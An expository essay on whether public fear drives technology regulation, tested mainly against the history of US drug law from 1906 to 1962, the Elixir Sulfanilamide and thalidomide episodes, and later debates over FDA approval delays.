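# Does fear drive technology regulation? The evidence from drugs, biotechnology, nuclear power, the internet and AI

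## The claim that fear drives regulation, and how it can be tested

Risk regulation is the body of law through which governments limit the dangers of products, industries and technologies. In *The Government of Risk*, Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin asked why governments regulate some risks aggressively and others only modestly. One popular answer is that governments restrict a new technology according to how much the public fears it, with little regard for the harm it has actually done. People give this explanation for the regulation of medicines, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and, lately, artificial intelligence.

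The best-known scholarly source for the claim is a law review article, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999). It starts from a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example. In an availability cascade, talk about a risk makes it seem more likely, which leads to more talk. People who know little about the danger adopt what others seem to believe, and people who privately doubt it go along to avoid disapproval. A striking event usually starts the process. Activists, companies, journalists or officials may then promote it for their own ends, and legislators, agencies and courts act on the resulting belief, which may be false. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls the availability cascade the most important idea he has come across in 20 years.

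Kuran and Sunstein's claim was more limited than the popular version. They wrote that such campaigns often do good by getting an apathetic public to debate a long-neglected problem. They chose their examples, including the Love Canal waste dump and the apple chemical Alar, to illustrate scares that had led to harmful rules, not to represent all regulation.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that public fear determines which technologies governments regulate, when, and how strictly. If that were true, someone could predict most of the law from good surveys of public fear, without any accident statistics.

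The weak form of the claim is that fear decides only which subjects reach the political agenda. On this view, lobbyists, officials, judges and the wording of old bills then determine whether a law passes and what it contains. A frightening technology should therefore get political attention, but strict rules may or may not follow. The US Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 appears to fit this pattern. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) found that sensational journalism influenced when the Act passed, while organised interests fought over its contents.

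### What counts as dread, harm and regulation

Public dread here means strong fear of a hazard that people see as catastrophic, involuntary or uncontrollable. Where surveys exist, they measure it. Newspaper coverage is a poor substitute because it mostly reflects attention, and people can pay close attention to something without fearing it.

Measured harm means deaths, injuries or losses already documented when the rule was made. It excludes harm discovered later and harm that experts only forecast. Regulation means binding rules on what people may make, sell or do. One of the strictest common forms is premarket approval, which bans the sale of a product until a regulator clears it.

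This definition excludes decisions by companies, though public fear can ruin a technology's prospects through them without any new law. Dana (2011), in *Public Acceptance and the Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, describes how food brands afraid of losing customers pressed their suppliers to avoid genetically modified ingredients.

Experts' worry and distrust of companies are both easy to mistake for public dread. A few hundred scientists can be alarmed about a line of research that most voters have never heard of, and their alarm can still lead to rules. People can also think a manufacturer is dishonest without thinking its product is catastrophic. That distrust should lead them to demand disclosure and liability more than a ban.

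The last is officials' fear of blame. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* cites a passage in James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reluctance to approve drugs whose side effects might bring public denunciation. Officials who fear a future outcry may be very cautious even while the public is calm. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradox of Regulation* (2013) similarly distinguishes actuarial risk, which experts assess, from socio-cultural risk, which shows up as collective anxiety, and from political risk. A regulatory regime can be good at managing political risk even if it is bad at reducing actuarial risk.

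### The tragedy narrative and the focusing event

In the usual story of how fear becomes law, called the tragedy narrative, a disaster causes an outcry, which leads to a new law. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, take the phrase from the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, who treats the story as an alternative to capture theory, the view that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. The "tragedy" can be a sudden accident such as the Bhopal gas leak, a slow epidemic such as the birth defects from thalidomide, or a piece of journalism such as Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*. Carpenter and Sin thought scholars had repeated the story far more often than they had examined it, and used the US drug law of 1938 to examine it themselves.

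A focusing event is a more modest idea. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws officials' attention to a problem. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021) that Kingdon's definition was loose and that Thomas Birkland tightened it. For Birkland, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, concentrates that harm on a place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He kept the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much an event will matter.

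In Kingdon's scheme, the push acts on only one of three streams. Problems compete for attention in one, experts and advocates keep solutions ready in another, and the third consists of parties, interest groups and the national mood. Change becomes possible when somebody joins the three. An event can therefore put a subject on the agenda without changing policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, which seize attention but do not often change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Even a new law may do little more than send extra money to existing programmes.

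In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. This supports the weak claim, but the tragedy narrative also depends on the later steps.

### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that governments respond to real harm. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) tested a strict version of this, in which the state provides only minimal protection where markets and lawsuits fail because it is too difficult or expensive for people to inform themselves or opt out. Of four British regimes, covering radon in homes, dangerous dogs, pesticide residues and benzene in the air, only the one for dogs fitted this explanation, and it did so imperfectly. Dangerous dogs were also the subject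 of a classic media scare. A rule can follow a panic and still be roughly proportionate to the harm, so the panic alone does not establish what caused the rule.

Hood and colleagues explained the misfits partly by public opinion and partly by client politics, in which the best-organised interests shape policy. Wilson used the term more narrowly, for policies whose benefits go to a few and whose costs fall on many. Client politics can look like fear. When margarine reached American shops in the 1870s, dairy producers called it "the greasy counterfeit" and lobbied against it, and in 1886 Congress taxed it at two cents a pound. Law and Libecap count that tax among the laws closely tied to one industry's efforts to weaken a rival, though the warnings about margarine, read alone, would suggest that it came from public alarm.

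Another explanation is that regulation comes mainly from agencies and reformers who already have a bill or rule written, often one that has stalled. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, Wilson (1975) argued that such drafts stall because the industry facing a new rule sees a serious threat and fights it, while the many people who would gain a little from it are unorganised. He thought a bill could overcome this opposition only in special circumstances, such as a crisis, a scandal, an extraordinary majority in the legislature, an especially vigorous president, or the support of the media. In three of the four waves of American regulatory lawmaking he counted between 1887 and the late 1960s, the president's party held extraordinary majorities in both houses for at least part of the time.

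Last, courts and legislatures differ from place to place. Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, compared several Western European states and found that a single dog bite could force politicians to act in the right political conditions. Their closer study of Germany and the United Kingdom found that institutions still shaped what the politicians did.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same law. A real injury may frighten people, and their fear may help pass a stalled bill that an industry has already rewritten to suit itself. It is therefore useful to ask how much of a given law would have been different if the public had been calm.

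### Four tests

**Timing.** The strong form of the claim requires fear to rise before the rule is drafted, not just before the final vote. If fear was flat or falling when the rule appeared, or rose only afterwards, that counts against both forms of the claim. If the text was written years before the scare began, that counts against only the strong form.

Passing this test is weak evidence, though. A study summarized by the European Corporate Governance Institute compared the timing of corporate scandals and financial regulation in 26 countries over more than 200 years, with over 2,000 episodes of scandal. Scandals tended to precede regulation, but regulation also tended to precede scandals. When both come in waves, it is easy to find one shortly before the other.

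One test is whether the strictest rules apply to the technologies people dread or to those that have hurt them. Only technologies that are dreaded but have done little harm, or that have done harm but are not dreaded, can show which. Light rules on a much-feared technology, or premarket approval for one that nobody feared, would count against the strong claim but not the weak one, which implies nothing about how strict the rules will be.

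Precaution, which means restricting an activity before its harm has been established, can rest on expert estimates of risk as well as on fear. Strict rules on a technology with few recorded victims are therefore not enough to show that fear drove regulation. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* groups nuclear power with civil aviation as systems with a small chance of very destructive failure, where engineers and regulators build in layers of redundant protection because they cannot calculate the risk well. To attribute such rules to fear, one has to show that they go beyond what experts wanted at the time.

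One test is whether a rule's content addresses what people feared. Suppose the public fears poisoning and the legislature passes a labelling law that the largest producers had asked for. Fear may explain when that law passed, but it hardly explains what the law requires. Provisions that address the feared hazard support the strong claim, while those that match an old draft or a lobby's request count against it. The passage of a law is weak evidence by itself. *Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, describes responses to crises that range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards.

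One test is to compare countries. If two countries are equally afraid of a technology and one bans it while the other permits it, something besides fear made the difference. Something besides fear also influenced the rules if two countries have very different levels of fear but regulate in nearly the same way.

Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that the availability heuristic helps to explain why nations differ in the risks they perceive. That may well be right, but people may be tempted to reason in a circle, inferring a nation's fears from its laws and then using those fears to explain the laws. The test works only when the evidence of fear comes from a source other than the laws themselves.

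The strong claim has to do well on all four tests across most technologies. For the weak claim, timing matters most. It would be refuted if rules repeatedly appeared without a rise in public concern and subjects the public dreaded repeatedly failed to get a hearing.

### Two traps

Suppose 100 new products appear in a country and twenty of them frighten the public. Parliament regulates five of those twenty and twenty of the other eighty. That is one in four of each group, so fear made no difference to whether a product was regulated. But a historian looking for instructive cases will find the five scares that ended in laws, because people remember those. The historian will overlook the fifteen scares that led to no law and the twenty laws passed without a scare, so fear will seem to explain all five cases.

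Real collections of cases have this problem. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say in *Recalibrating risk* that they chose crises after which regulation typically changed, because they wanted to study how it changes. They acknowledge that this leaves out cases such as Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, which perhaps led to no significant regulatory change, and the American Acid Rain Program of 1990, which was not preceded by a crisis.

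It helps to count all the major laws in a field, including those passed outside a crisis. Romano (2024) examined 25 major US banking statutes and found that Congress passed ten of them during a financial crisis or within two years of its end, and fifteen at other times. Judging whether ten is a lot also requires knowing how much of the period counts as crisis.

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, examined individual votes in the US House of Representatives. According to a press account, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), the study compared votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002 with votes on 15 bills that came directly after five famous disasters, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. On average, representatives were less likely to vote for the bills tied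 to the disasters, although liberal members from the Northeast were more likely to. The bills did reach a vote, as the weak claim would predict. But the tragedy narrative requires disasters to win over the average member, and these do not seem to have done so. However, bills written after a disaster may impose stricter requirements than ordinary bills, which would lose votes however frightened the members were.

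The other trap is to measure harm after regulation has reduced it. Suppose one of the five frightening products that Parliament regulated in the invented country is a gas heater. It kills thirty people in its first year, Parliament requires a shut-off valve, and deaths fall to one a year. Forty years later, an analyst compares the cost of the valves with one death a year and concludes that Parliament panicked. The analyst should have used the thirty deaths on record when Parliament acted.

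No such number exists for rules made before the product went on sale. The best substitutes are the records of near misses and of places that regulated later or not at all. For rare catastrophes, even these may not be enough. Parson counts nuclear power and aviation as successes of risk management, but warns that a low death toll does not prove a risk is well managed, and that a few decades may be too short to tell.

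## Drug law in the United States, 1906 to 1962

Congress built American drug law in three main steps: the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 and the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. The 1938 and 1962 laws each came within a year of a drug disaster becoming known, and many writers treat them as clear cases of lawmaking driven by fear. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, an article critical of animal testing, cites rules from both as prime examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic".

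The 1906 Act dealt mostly with labels and purity. It did not prohibit harmful drugs, as Cavers (1939) pointed out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The government could not stop the sale of even a lethal drug if it met its stated strength and carried no false label. In 1911 the Supreme Court weakened the Act further by ruling that the ban on false labels did not cover claims about what a drug could cure. Congress partly fixed this in 1912, but the new wording required prosecutors to prove fraud as well as falsehood, which protected any seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy. The producer of Banbar, a horsetail-weed extract that some diabetics took instead of insulin, was tried under this clause and won. The Act did not cover cosmetics or medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), not the FDA, policed advertising.

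### The bill of 1933

The bill that became the 1938 Act began inside the government. Rexford Tugwell, who joined the Department of Agriculture under the new Roosevelt administration, asked Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, whether the old law was adequate. Campbell confirmed the weaknesses that critics had alleged, and Roosevelt agreed to a revision. A group of mostly FDA officials and department lawyers began drafting it in late March 1933. Cavers, a law professor at Duke, was one of three outside advisers and later called himself a biased judge of the result.

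The public had shown some concern. Cavers thought that *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, a best-seller that year, and a few earlier consumer books had first made the law's defects widely known. But he traced most of the bill's contents to what the FDA had learned from enforcing the old Act.

Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it. It would have banned drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed, extended the law to cosmetics and medical devices, required warnings and ingredient lists, and given the FDA control of advertising. It would not have required anyone to check a drug before it went on sale. The drafters had been told to keep the FDA as a policing body that acted against violations after they occurred. Cavers believed that a licensing system, if feasible, would have protected consumers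 much better. In 1939 he judged that Congress would not have accepted such a system, given the trouble the milder bill had run into. He also doubted that anyone yet had the science or the administrative machinery to run one.

The drug trade attacked the bill at once, claiming that it would take away Americans' right to treat themselves and make the secretary of agriculture a "Czar" over the industry. Magazine and newspaper publishers, who earned part of their income from drug advertising, were mostly silent or hostile. Lawyers for the industry wrote rival bills. A statute barred the FDA from spending public money to lobby Congress, so the agency assembled an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products that it could not act against under the 1906 Act. A columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors", and the industry's furious complaints helped publicise it.

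Copeland spent the next four years trading concessions. Two senators with large drug firms in their states, Josiah Bailey of North Carolina and Bennett Clark of Missouri, led a fight to stop the FDA from seizing a suspect product in many places at once, and won the vote by 44 to 29. The Senate passed the bill in May 1935. The House passed its own version in June 1936, by 151 to 27, but left control of advertising with the FTC, which had lobbied hard to keep it. Copeland offered to give the FDA control over only the advertising that affected health. The House rejected this by 190 to 70, and the bill died. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, and the House again failed to act.

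Hardly anyone outside the trades and some women's organisations followed this. Cavers could find only one front-page mention of the bill in the *New York Times*, and that story was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Even so, Cavers wrote, there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The companies depended on their customers' goodwill, and many feared that defeating the bill outright would look like an admission that they could not withstand regulation. They wanted a law that was narrow enough for them to tolerate but that the public would accept as reform.

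Cavers's evidence makes it hard to argue that public fear was moving the bill forward between 1933 and the autumn of 1937, although evidence about attention cannot prove that Americans were calm about their medicines. The bargaining in those years looks much more like client politics, centred on an agency's draft.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective drug for streptococcal infections, sold as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the firm's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not toxicity, and the firm sent out 633 shipments. A few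 animal tests, or a look at the published literature, would have shown that the solvent was poisonous.

Patients died of kidney failure after one to three weeks of severe pain. Many were children with sore throats. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) puts the death toll at 105. Cavers, writing soon after the deaths, put it at at least 73 and perhaps over 90. The FDA sent out nearly its whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons of the elixir.

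The FDA's legal ground for seizing the product was thin. An "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not, so the label was false. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it. Campbell publicly used this point to press for a new law. A mother whose daughter had died wrote to Roosevelt to beg him to stop such sales.

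Officials helped create the outcry. Daniel Carpenter, whose *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* studied the 1938 Act, later argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, that the agency and its allies in Congress did more than the catastrophe itself to produce the laws of 1938 and 1962. According to a review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, news coverage of the deaths was limited at first, and sympathy grew after a government report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in Reason by the political scientist Keith Whittington, adds that the press had played the story down as one about Black southerners taking a treatment for venereal disease, until Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, distributed photographs of the girl. The two reviews disagree about the victims. Asterisk's reviewer describes them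 as predominantly African-American men, while Whittington calls the early press picture inaccurate. Whittington's view fits better with Ballentine's account, in which many of the victims were children.

If officials had to publicise the event, as Carpenter argues, then the agency asking for more power was also shaping what people felt. The event and the public's horror were still real. Law and Libecap had tested a similar idea about the 1906 Act, that federal officials manipulated information to get the law passed.

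### What the deaths changed in the 1938 Act

In a short special session that autumn, Copeland introduced a separate bill, S. 3073. It banned interstate sale of any drug not generally recognised as safe unless the packer held a notice from the secretary of agriculture finding that the drug was "not unsafe for use". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate on 5 May 1938. By then the House committee had put Chapman's text, with minor changes, into the main bill, and that text became the new-drug section of the Act.

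Cavers's history of the drafts makes it possible to date the main provisions.

| Provision | First appeared | Outcome in 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on drugs dangerous when used as labelled | 1933 bill | Kept |
| Coverage of cosmetics and medical devices | 1933 bill | Kept, except for soap |
| Directions and warnings on drug labels | 1933 bill | Kept, reworded |
| FDA control of advertising | 1933 bill | Dropped; the FTC kept it |
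| Several government quality grades for each food | 1933 bill | Cut to one standard |
| Limits on seizing a product in many places at once | Senate amendment, 1935 | Kept in a mild form |
| Safety clearance for new drugs | Autumn 1937, after the deaths | Kept |
| Extra court review of regulations | House committee, 1938 | Kept in a softer form |
| Duty to reveal material facts in labelling | House committee, April 1938 | Kept |

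Three of these provisions came after the deaths, but only the clearance of new drugs was a response to them. The duty to reveal material facts replaced an older clause about medical opinion that the Senate had dropped in 1937, and apple growers won the provision for court review.

The new-drug section closely matches the fear. A manufacturer now had to send the government full reports of its safety tests, a list of ingredients, a description of how it made the drug, and samples and specimen labels on request. The secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe. The section took effect when Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, while most of the rest took effect a year later. It was milder than Copeland's version in that a company did not need a favourable finding. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless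 the secretary refused it or extended the period, up to a maximum of 180 days.

In 1938 the Senate thus passed, without debate, a rule that Cavers had thought politically impossible in 1933. This is the part of the 1938 story that best supports the strong claim. Carpenter's explanation weakens that support slightly, since Asterisk's reviewer reports that the FDA had been seeking the authority to approve drugs for some time before 1937. If so, its officials may have left that authority out of the bill they drafted in 1933 because they thought it unattainable. Either way, the deaths led to a clause granting the authority, which could be added to the stalled bill.

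It is less clear whether the deaths also led Congress to pass the rest of the Act. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a set of FDA anniversary posters, gives the familiar account that the bills stagnated under heavy resistance until outrage over the elixir spurred Congress to pass one. The dates lend this some support. The House had not acted on the bill since March 1937, and it passed a version less than eight months after the first reports of deaths. Ballentine is more careful, writing that Congress had resolved most of the arguments by 1937 and that the incident "hastened final enactment".

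But the quarrel over advertising, which had killed the bill in 1936, ended in the same months. In March 1938 Congress approved the Wheeler-Lea Act, which strengthened the FTC's powers over food, drug and cosmetic advertising instead of giving those powers to the FDA. The House committee had devised this plan before the elixir killed anyone. On another of the posters, the FDA notes that the dispute had held up the 1938 Act until Congress clarified the FTC's authority. Both obstacles to action disappeared over one winter, so nobody can say how many months sooner the Act passed because of the deaths.

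Before the elixir disaster, senators had voted for the bill in 1935 and again in March 1937, but the Senate and House had not reached agreement. Those votes contradict Wax's claim, in an interview for The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, that it took such a disaster to get the senators to vote.

In the spring of 1938, a few months after a mass poisoning, fruit growers were still able to bargain over the rules for poison in food, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fear drove Congress to act. Apple growers had been angry since 1933, when Tugwell briefly tightened the limit on lead arsenate, an insecticide that left traces on fruit. They now persuaded a majority of the House committee to let any federal district court suspend a regulation, even though there were more than 80 such courts and an adverse ruling by one would have stopped enforcement nationwide. Wallace wrote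 that keeping the 1906 law would be better than passing the bill with this provision. The House passed the bill anyway on 1 June, and a conference committee then softened the provision.

The outcry came before the new-drug section of the 1938 Act was drafted, as the strong claim requires, but more than four years after nearly everything else in the Act was drafted. The weak claim fits the timing better, though still imperfectly, because the bill had been on the congressional agenda since 1933 and no disaster had put it there.

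### Kefauver's bill on drug prices

The 1962 law began with a complaint about drug prices. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. *The Price of Pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes what emerged. Upjohn sold Orinase, a diabetes pill, for 14 cents a tablet when each cost one cent to make, and its president testified that the firm had set the price by comparison with competing treatments such as insulin. Several manufacturers had charged the same $5.10 for sixteen antibiotic tablets for almost a decade. Kefauver concluded that Americans paid 1.8 to 3 times as much for drugs as people elsewhere, and he blamed American patents, which covered the molecule itself and not just the process for making it.

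After 17 months of hearings he introduced S. 1552. It would have required companies to license their drugs to competitors after three years, for a fixed fee of eight per cent. Companies could have patented a slightly altered molecule only if it worked better than the original. The bill also required the FDA to judge whether drugs were effective and whether their advertising was truthful, and it required a simple generic name on every branded drug. These provisions also supported the campaign on prices, because proof of effectiveness would make it harder to sell trivial variations at a premium, and generic names would help patients and doctors find the cheaper product.

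The companies answered with advertisements in *Reader's Digest* and other magazines that presented their industry as a triumph of free enterprise over Soviet planning. The American Medical Association, which depended heavily on drug advertising in its journal, opposed the efficacy rule, arguing that only practising doctors could decide whether a drug worked. Kefauver refused to give up any part of the bill. President Kennedy, who had won a very narrow election, would not risk his political standing for it, and by the first half of 1962 the bill had stalled.

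The bill's efficacy requirement was a smaller change than the fight over it suggested. The FDA had already sometimes demanded proof of efficacy for drugs meant to treat deadly conditions, such as cancer, when a proven treatment existed. It reasoned that a worthless drug was unsafe if patients took it in place of one that worked. The bill would have turned this occasional practice, which had a doubtful legal basis, into a general requirement.

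### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A West German company sold thalidomide as an unusually safe sedative. It was on the market in more than 40 countries, and doctors also recommended it for morning sickness. On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States under the name Kevadon. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist it had recently hired. Despite heavy pressure from Merrell, she refused to approve the drug because the clinical evidence was thin, especially on the effects of long-term use.

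In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the manufacturer, and then a medical meeting, that thalidomide was causing severe malformations in newborns. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, independently reached the same conclusion. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 babies. Many countries had banned the drug by March 1962.

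The American uproar began only in July. On the 15th the *Washington Post* published a story by Morton Mintz headlined "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off of Market". Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story. Carpenter says the leak was timed to influence pending legislation, and Tantibanchachai writes that Kefauver alerted the press to revive his bill. Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August and signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October, less than three months after the article.

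The events of 1962 are stronger evidence for the weak claim than those of 1938. Kefauver's bill lacked the votes and the president's support before July and had both by October, and no parallel settlement, like the one over advertising, could explain the change instead. But the harm had been public knowledge in Germany for eight months by the time the scare reached American politics, and Kefauver, who needed the scare, chose when that happened.

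Margaret Hamburg, then head of the FDA, described the 1962 amendments in *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone* as Congress's response to the birth of thousands of malformed children. This is a fair description of some of the provisions. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 doctors as an experimental drug, without the FDA's knowledge, and about 20,000 Americans had taken it. The new law put clinical trials under FDA supervision and, with some exceptions, required participants' consent. It made companies report adverse effects promptly. It also ended the automatic approval allowed by the 1938 Act, so a new drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval.

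The chief new requirement, though, was "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a company could have met that standard and sold it. The safety clearance required since 1938 had kept it out of American pharmacies. The effectiveness rule came from a bill about high drug prices, and public fear of thalidomide supplied the votes to pass it. The FDA used the rule to reshape drug testing over the following decades.

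*Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, records that the revised bill stressed safety and efficacy after most of the measures to increase price competition had been removed. The patent changes were also dropped, and the industry defeated compulsory licensing, the proposal it had fought hardest. Kefauver had spent years collecting evidence of financial harm to patients, but the scare did not strengthen that part of his case.

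### Strict rules, real harm and the British response

Both laws were strict, and the 1938 Act introduced premarket approval for drugs in general. Neither helps much in deciding whether strictness follows dread or harm, because people had good reason to be afraid. The elixir killed about 105 people. The FDA found only 17 American births with defects linked to thalidomide, but the 1938 clearance rule had kept the drug off the American market, so the thousands of affected births abroad are a better measure of the harm Congress was trying to prevent.

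However, harm alone does not explain the timing. When Campbell spoke about the elixir in 1937, he listed other products that were already injuring people. Dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness and was still causing them, and cinchophen, often recommended for rheumatism, had killed patients by damaging their livers. These injuries had not led to a requirement for safety testing before sale. The elixir deaths occurred within a few weeks and were traced to a single product from one named company. This made them a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and his concept predicts the response better than the total number of deaths would.

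Britain and the United States responded differently to thalidomide. In Britain, where the drug had been on sale, the government created a Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" system for reporting adverse reactions, as *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* recounts. Both measures addressed the danger people had just learned about. British officials had also worried about the cost of medicines since the early 1950s, but had decided against regulating it for fear of hurting a valuable export industry. The United States had far fewer victims but adopted a general efficacy requirement, apparently because Kefauver had already written one when the story broke.

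## Drug approval after 1962: caution, delay and pressure for speed

The 1962 amendments let the FDA take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Its officials can err by approving a drug that harms people or by delaying one that would have helped them.

When regulators approve a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, and their doctors can trace the harm to the drug. The victims of delay mostly can't be identified. A patient who dies of a heart attack while a useful drug is under review looks like any other heart patient, and the family has probably never heard of the drug. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, made this point in *Deadly Overcaution*. If a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, it asked, how many people died yesterday while waiting for the FDA to act?

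Officials hear much more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying a useful one. Henninger's *Drug Lag* quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, as saying that Congress had held more hearings to criticise drug approvals than the agency could count. Staff who approved a controversial drug could expect an investigation. Schmidt had an interest in blaming Congress for his agency's slowness, but the incentive he described was real.

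### Why a regulator might wait too long

Suppose a new heart drug would save ten lives a month, but has a one-in-ten chance of having a side effect that would kill 2,000 people before anyone traced the deaths to the drug. If testing reveals the side effect, doctors can screen out the patients at risk, so the drug goes on sale either way. Longer testing makes the FDA less likely to miss the side effect.

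| Months of testing | Chance of a missed side effect | Expected deaths from the drug | Deaths from waiting | Total deaths | Total if drug deaths count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 200 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 4% | 80 | 60 | 140 | 460 |
| 12 | 2% | 40 | 120 | 160 | 320 |
| 18 | 1% | 20 | 180 | 200 | 280 |
| 24 | 0.5% | 10 | 240 | 250 | 290 |

Of these options, six months of testing leads to the fewest deaths. But suppose officials care five times as much about a death caused by the drug as about one caused by waiting, because only the drug deaths will get them called before Congress. They will then test for 18 months. The extra year leads to 60 more deaths on average, and the total is no better than if they had approved the drug on the first day.

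Some delay is still sensible. Over ten years this drug would save 1,200 people, against 200 expected deaths from an untested side effect. Six months of testing is worthwhile even though the benefits exceed the dangers from the start. In Carpenter's mathematical model in *Protection without Capture* (2004), a rational agency keeps learning about a drug after its expected benefits exceed its dangers, because approval is hard to reverse. A long review is therefore not, by itself, evidence that officials feared blame.

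Fear of blame makes approval even harder to reverse. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) argue in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* that the FDA cannot repair its reputation by quickly recalling a bad drug, because a recall amounts to admitting the mistake.

### Peltzman and the drug lag

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 amendments had harmed patients. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a single chemical formula that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

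To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962:

n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new chemical entities in a year. X and P measure prescription sales and spending on doctors, respectively, about two years earlier, and N is the number of new chemical entities that companies had already introduced. A growing market gives companies a reason to develop more drugs, while a large existing stock leaves fewer new ones to add. The equation accounted for most of the variation before 1962, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. It predicted about 41 a year afterwards. Peltzman attributed the whole gap between the predicted and actual numbers, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

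The loss would matter less if the missing drugs would have been useless. Peltzman tested this in several ways, and the test most favourable to the law used the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. On his deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share fell by about half, but he thought the difference might be chance, and patients had not been spending much on bad drugs before the law.

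Peltzman estimated that Americans were losing benefits worth $300–400 million a year from drugs that never appeared. They saved at most $100–150 million on ineffective drugs, and weaker competition cost them about $50 million. The net effect resembled a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. These figures left out unusually harmful or valuable drugs, which he analysed separately. He concluded that they made the net loss larger.

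Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman had blamed regulation for everything his equation failed to predict. Safety tests also became more sophisticated and expensive in those years, and companies might have adopted them without any law. The FDA argued first that the number of important new drugs had held steady, and later that researchers had already made the easier discoveries. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that thalidomide had made patients, doctors and companies warier of new drugs. He thought their caution would have cut the number of new drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". If he was right, fear reduced innovation independently of regulation.

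A comparison with Britain answers some of these objections. Peltzman cited figures from the pharmacologist William Wardell showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A shortage of discoveries should have reduced the number of new drugs in both countries. Wariness after thalidomide should have done the same, probably more so in Britain, where the drug had been on sale. American regulation therefore probably caused a good part of the fall, though not necessarily all 25 drugs a year.

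The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968, according to Seidman in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

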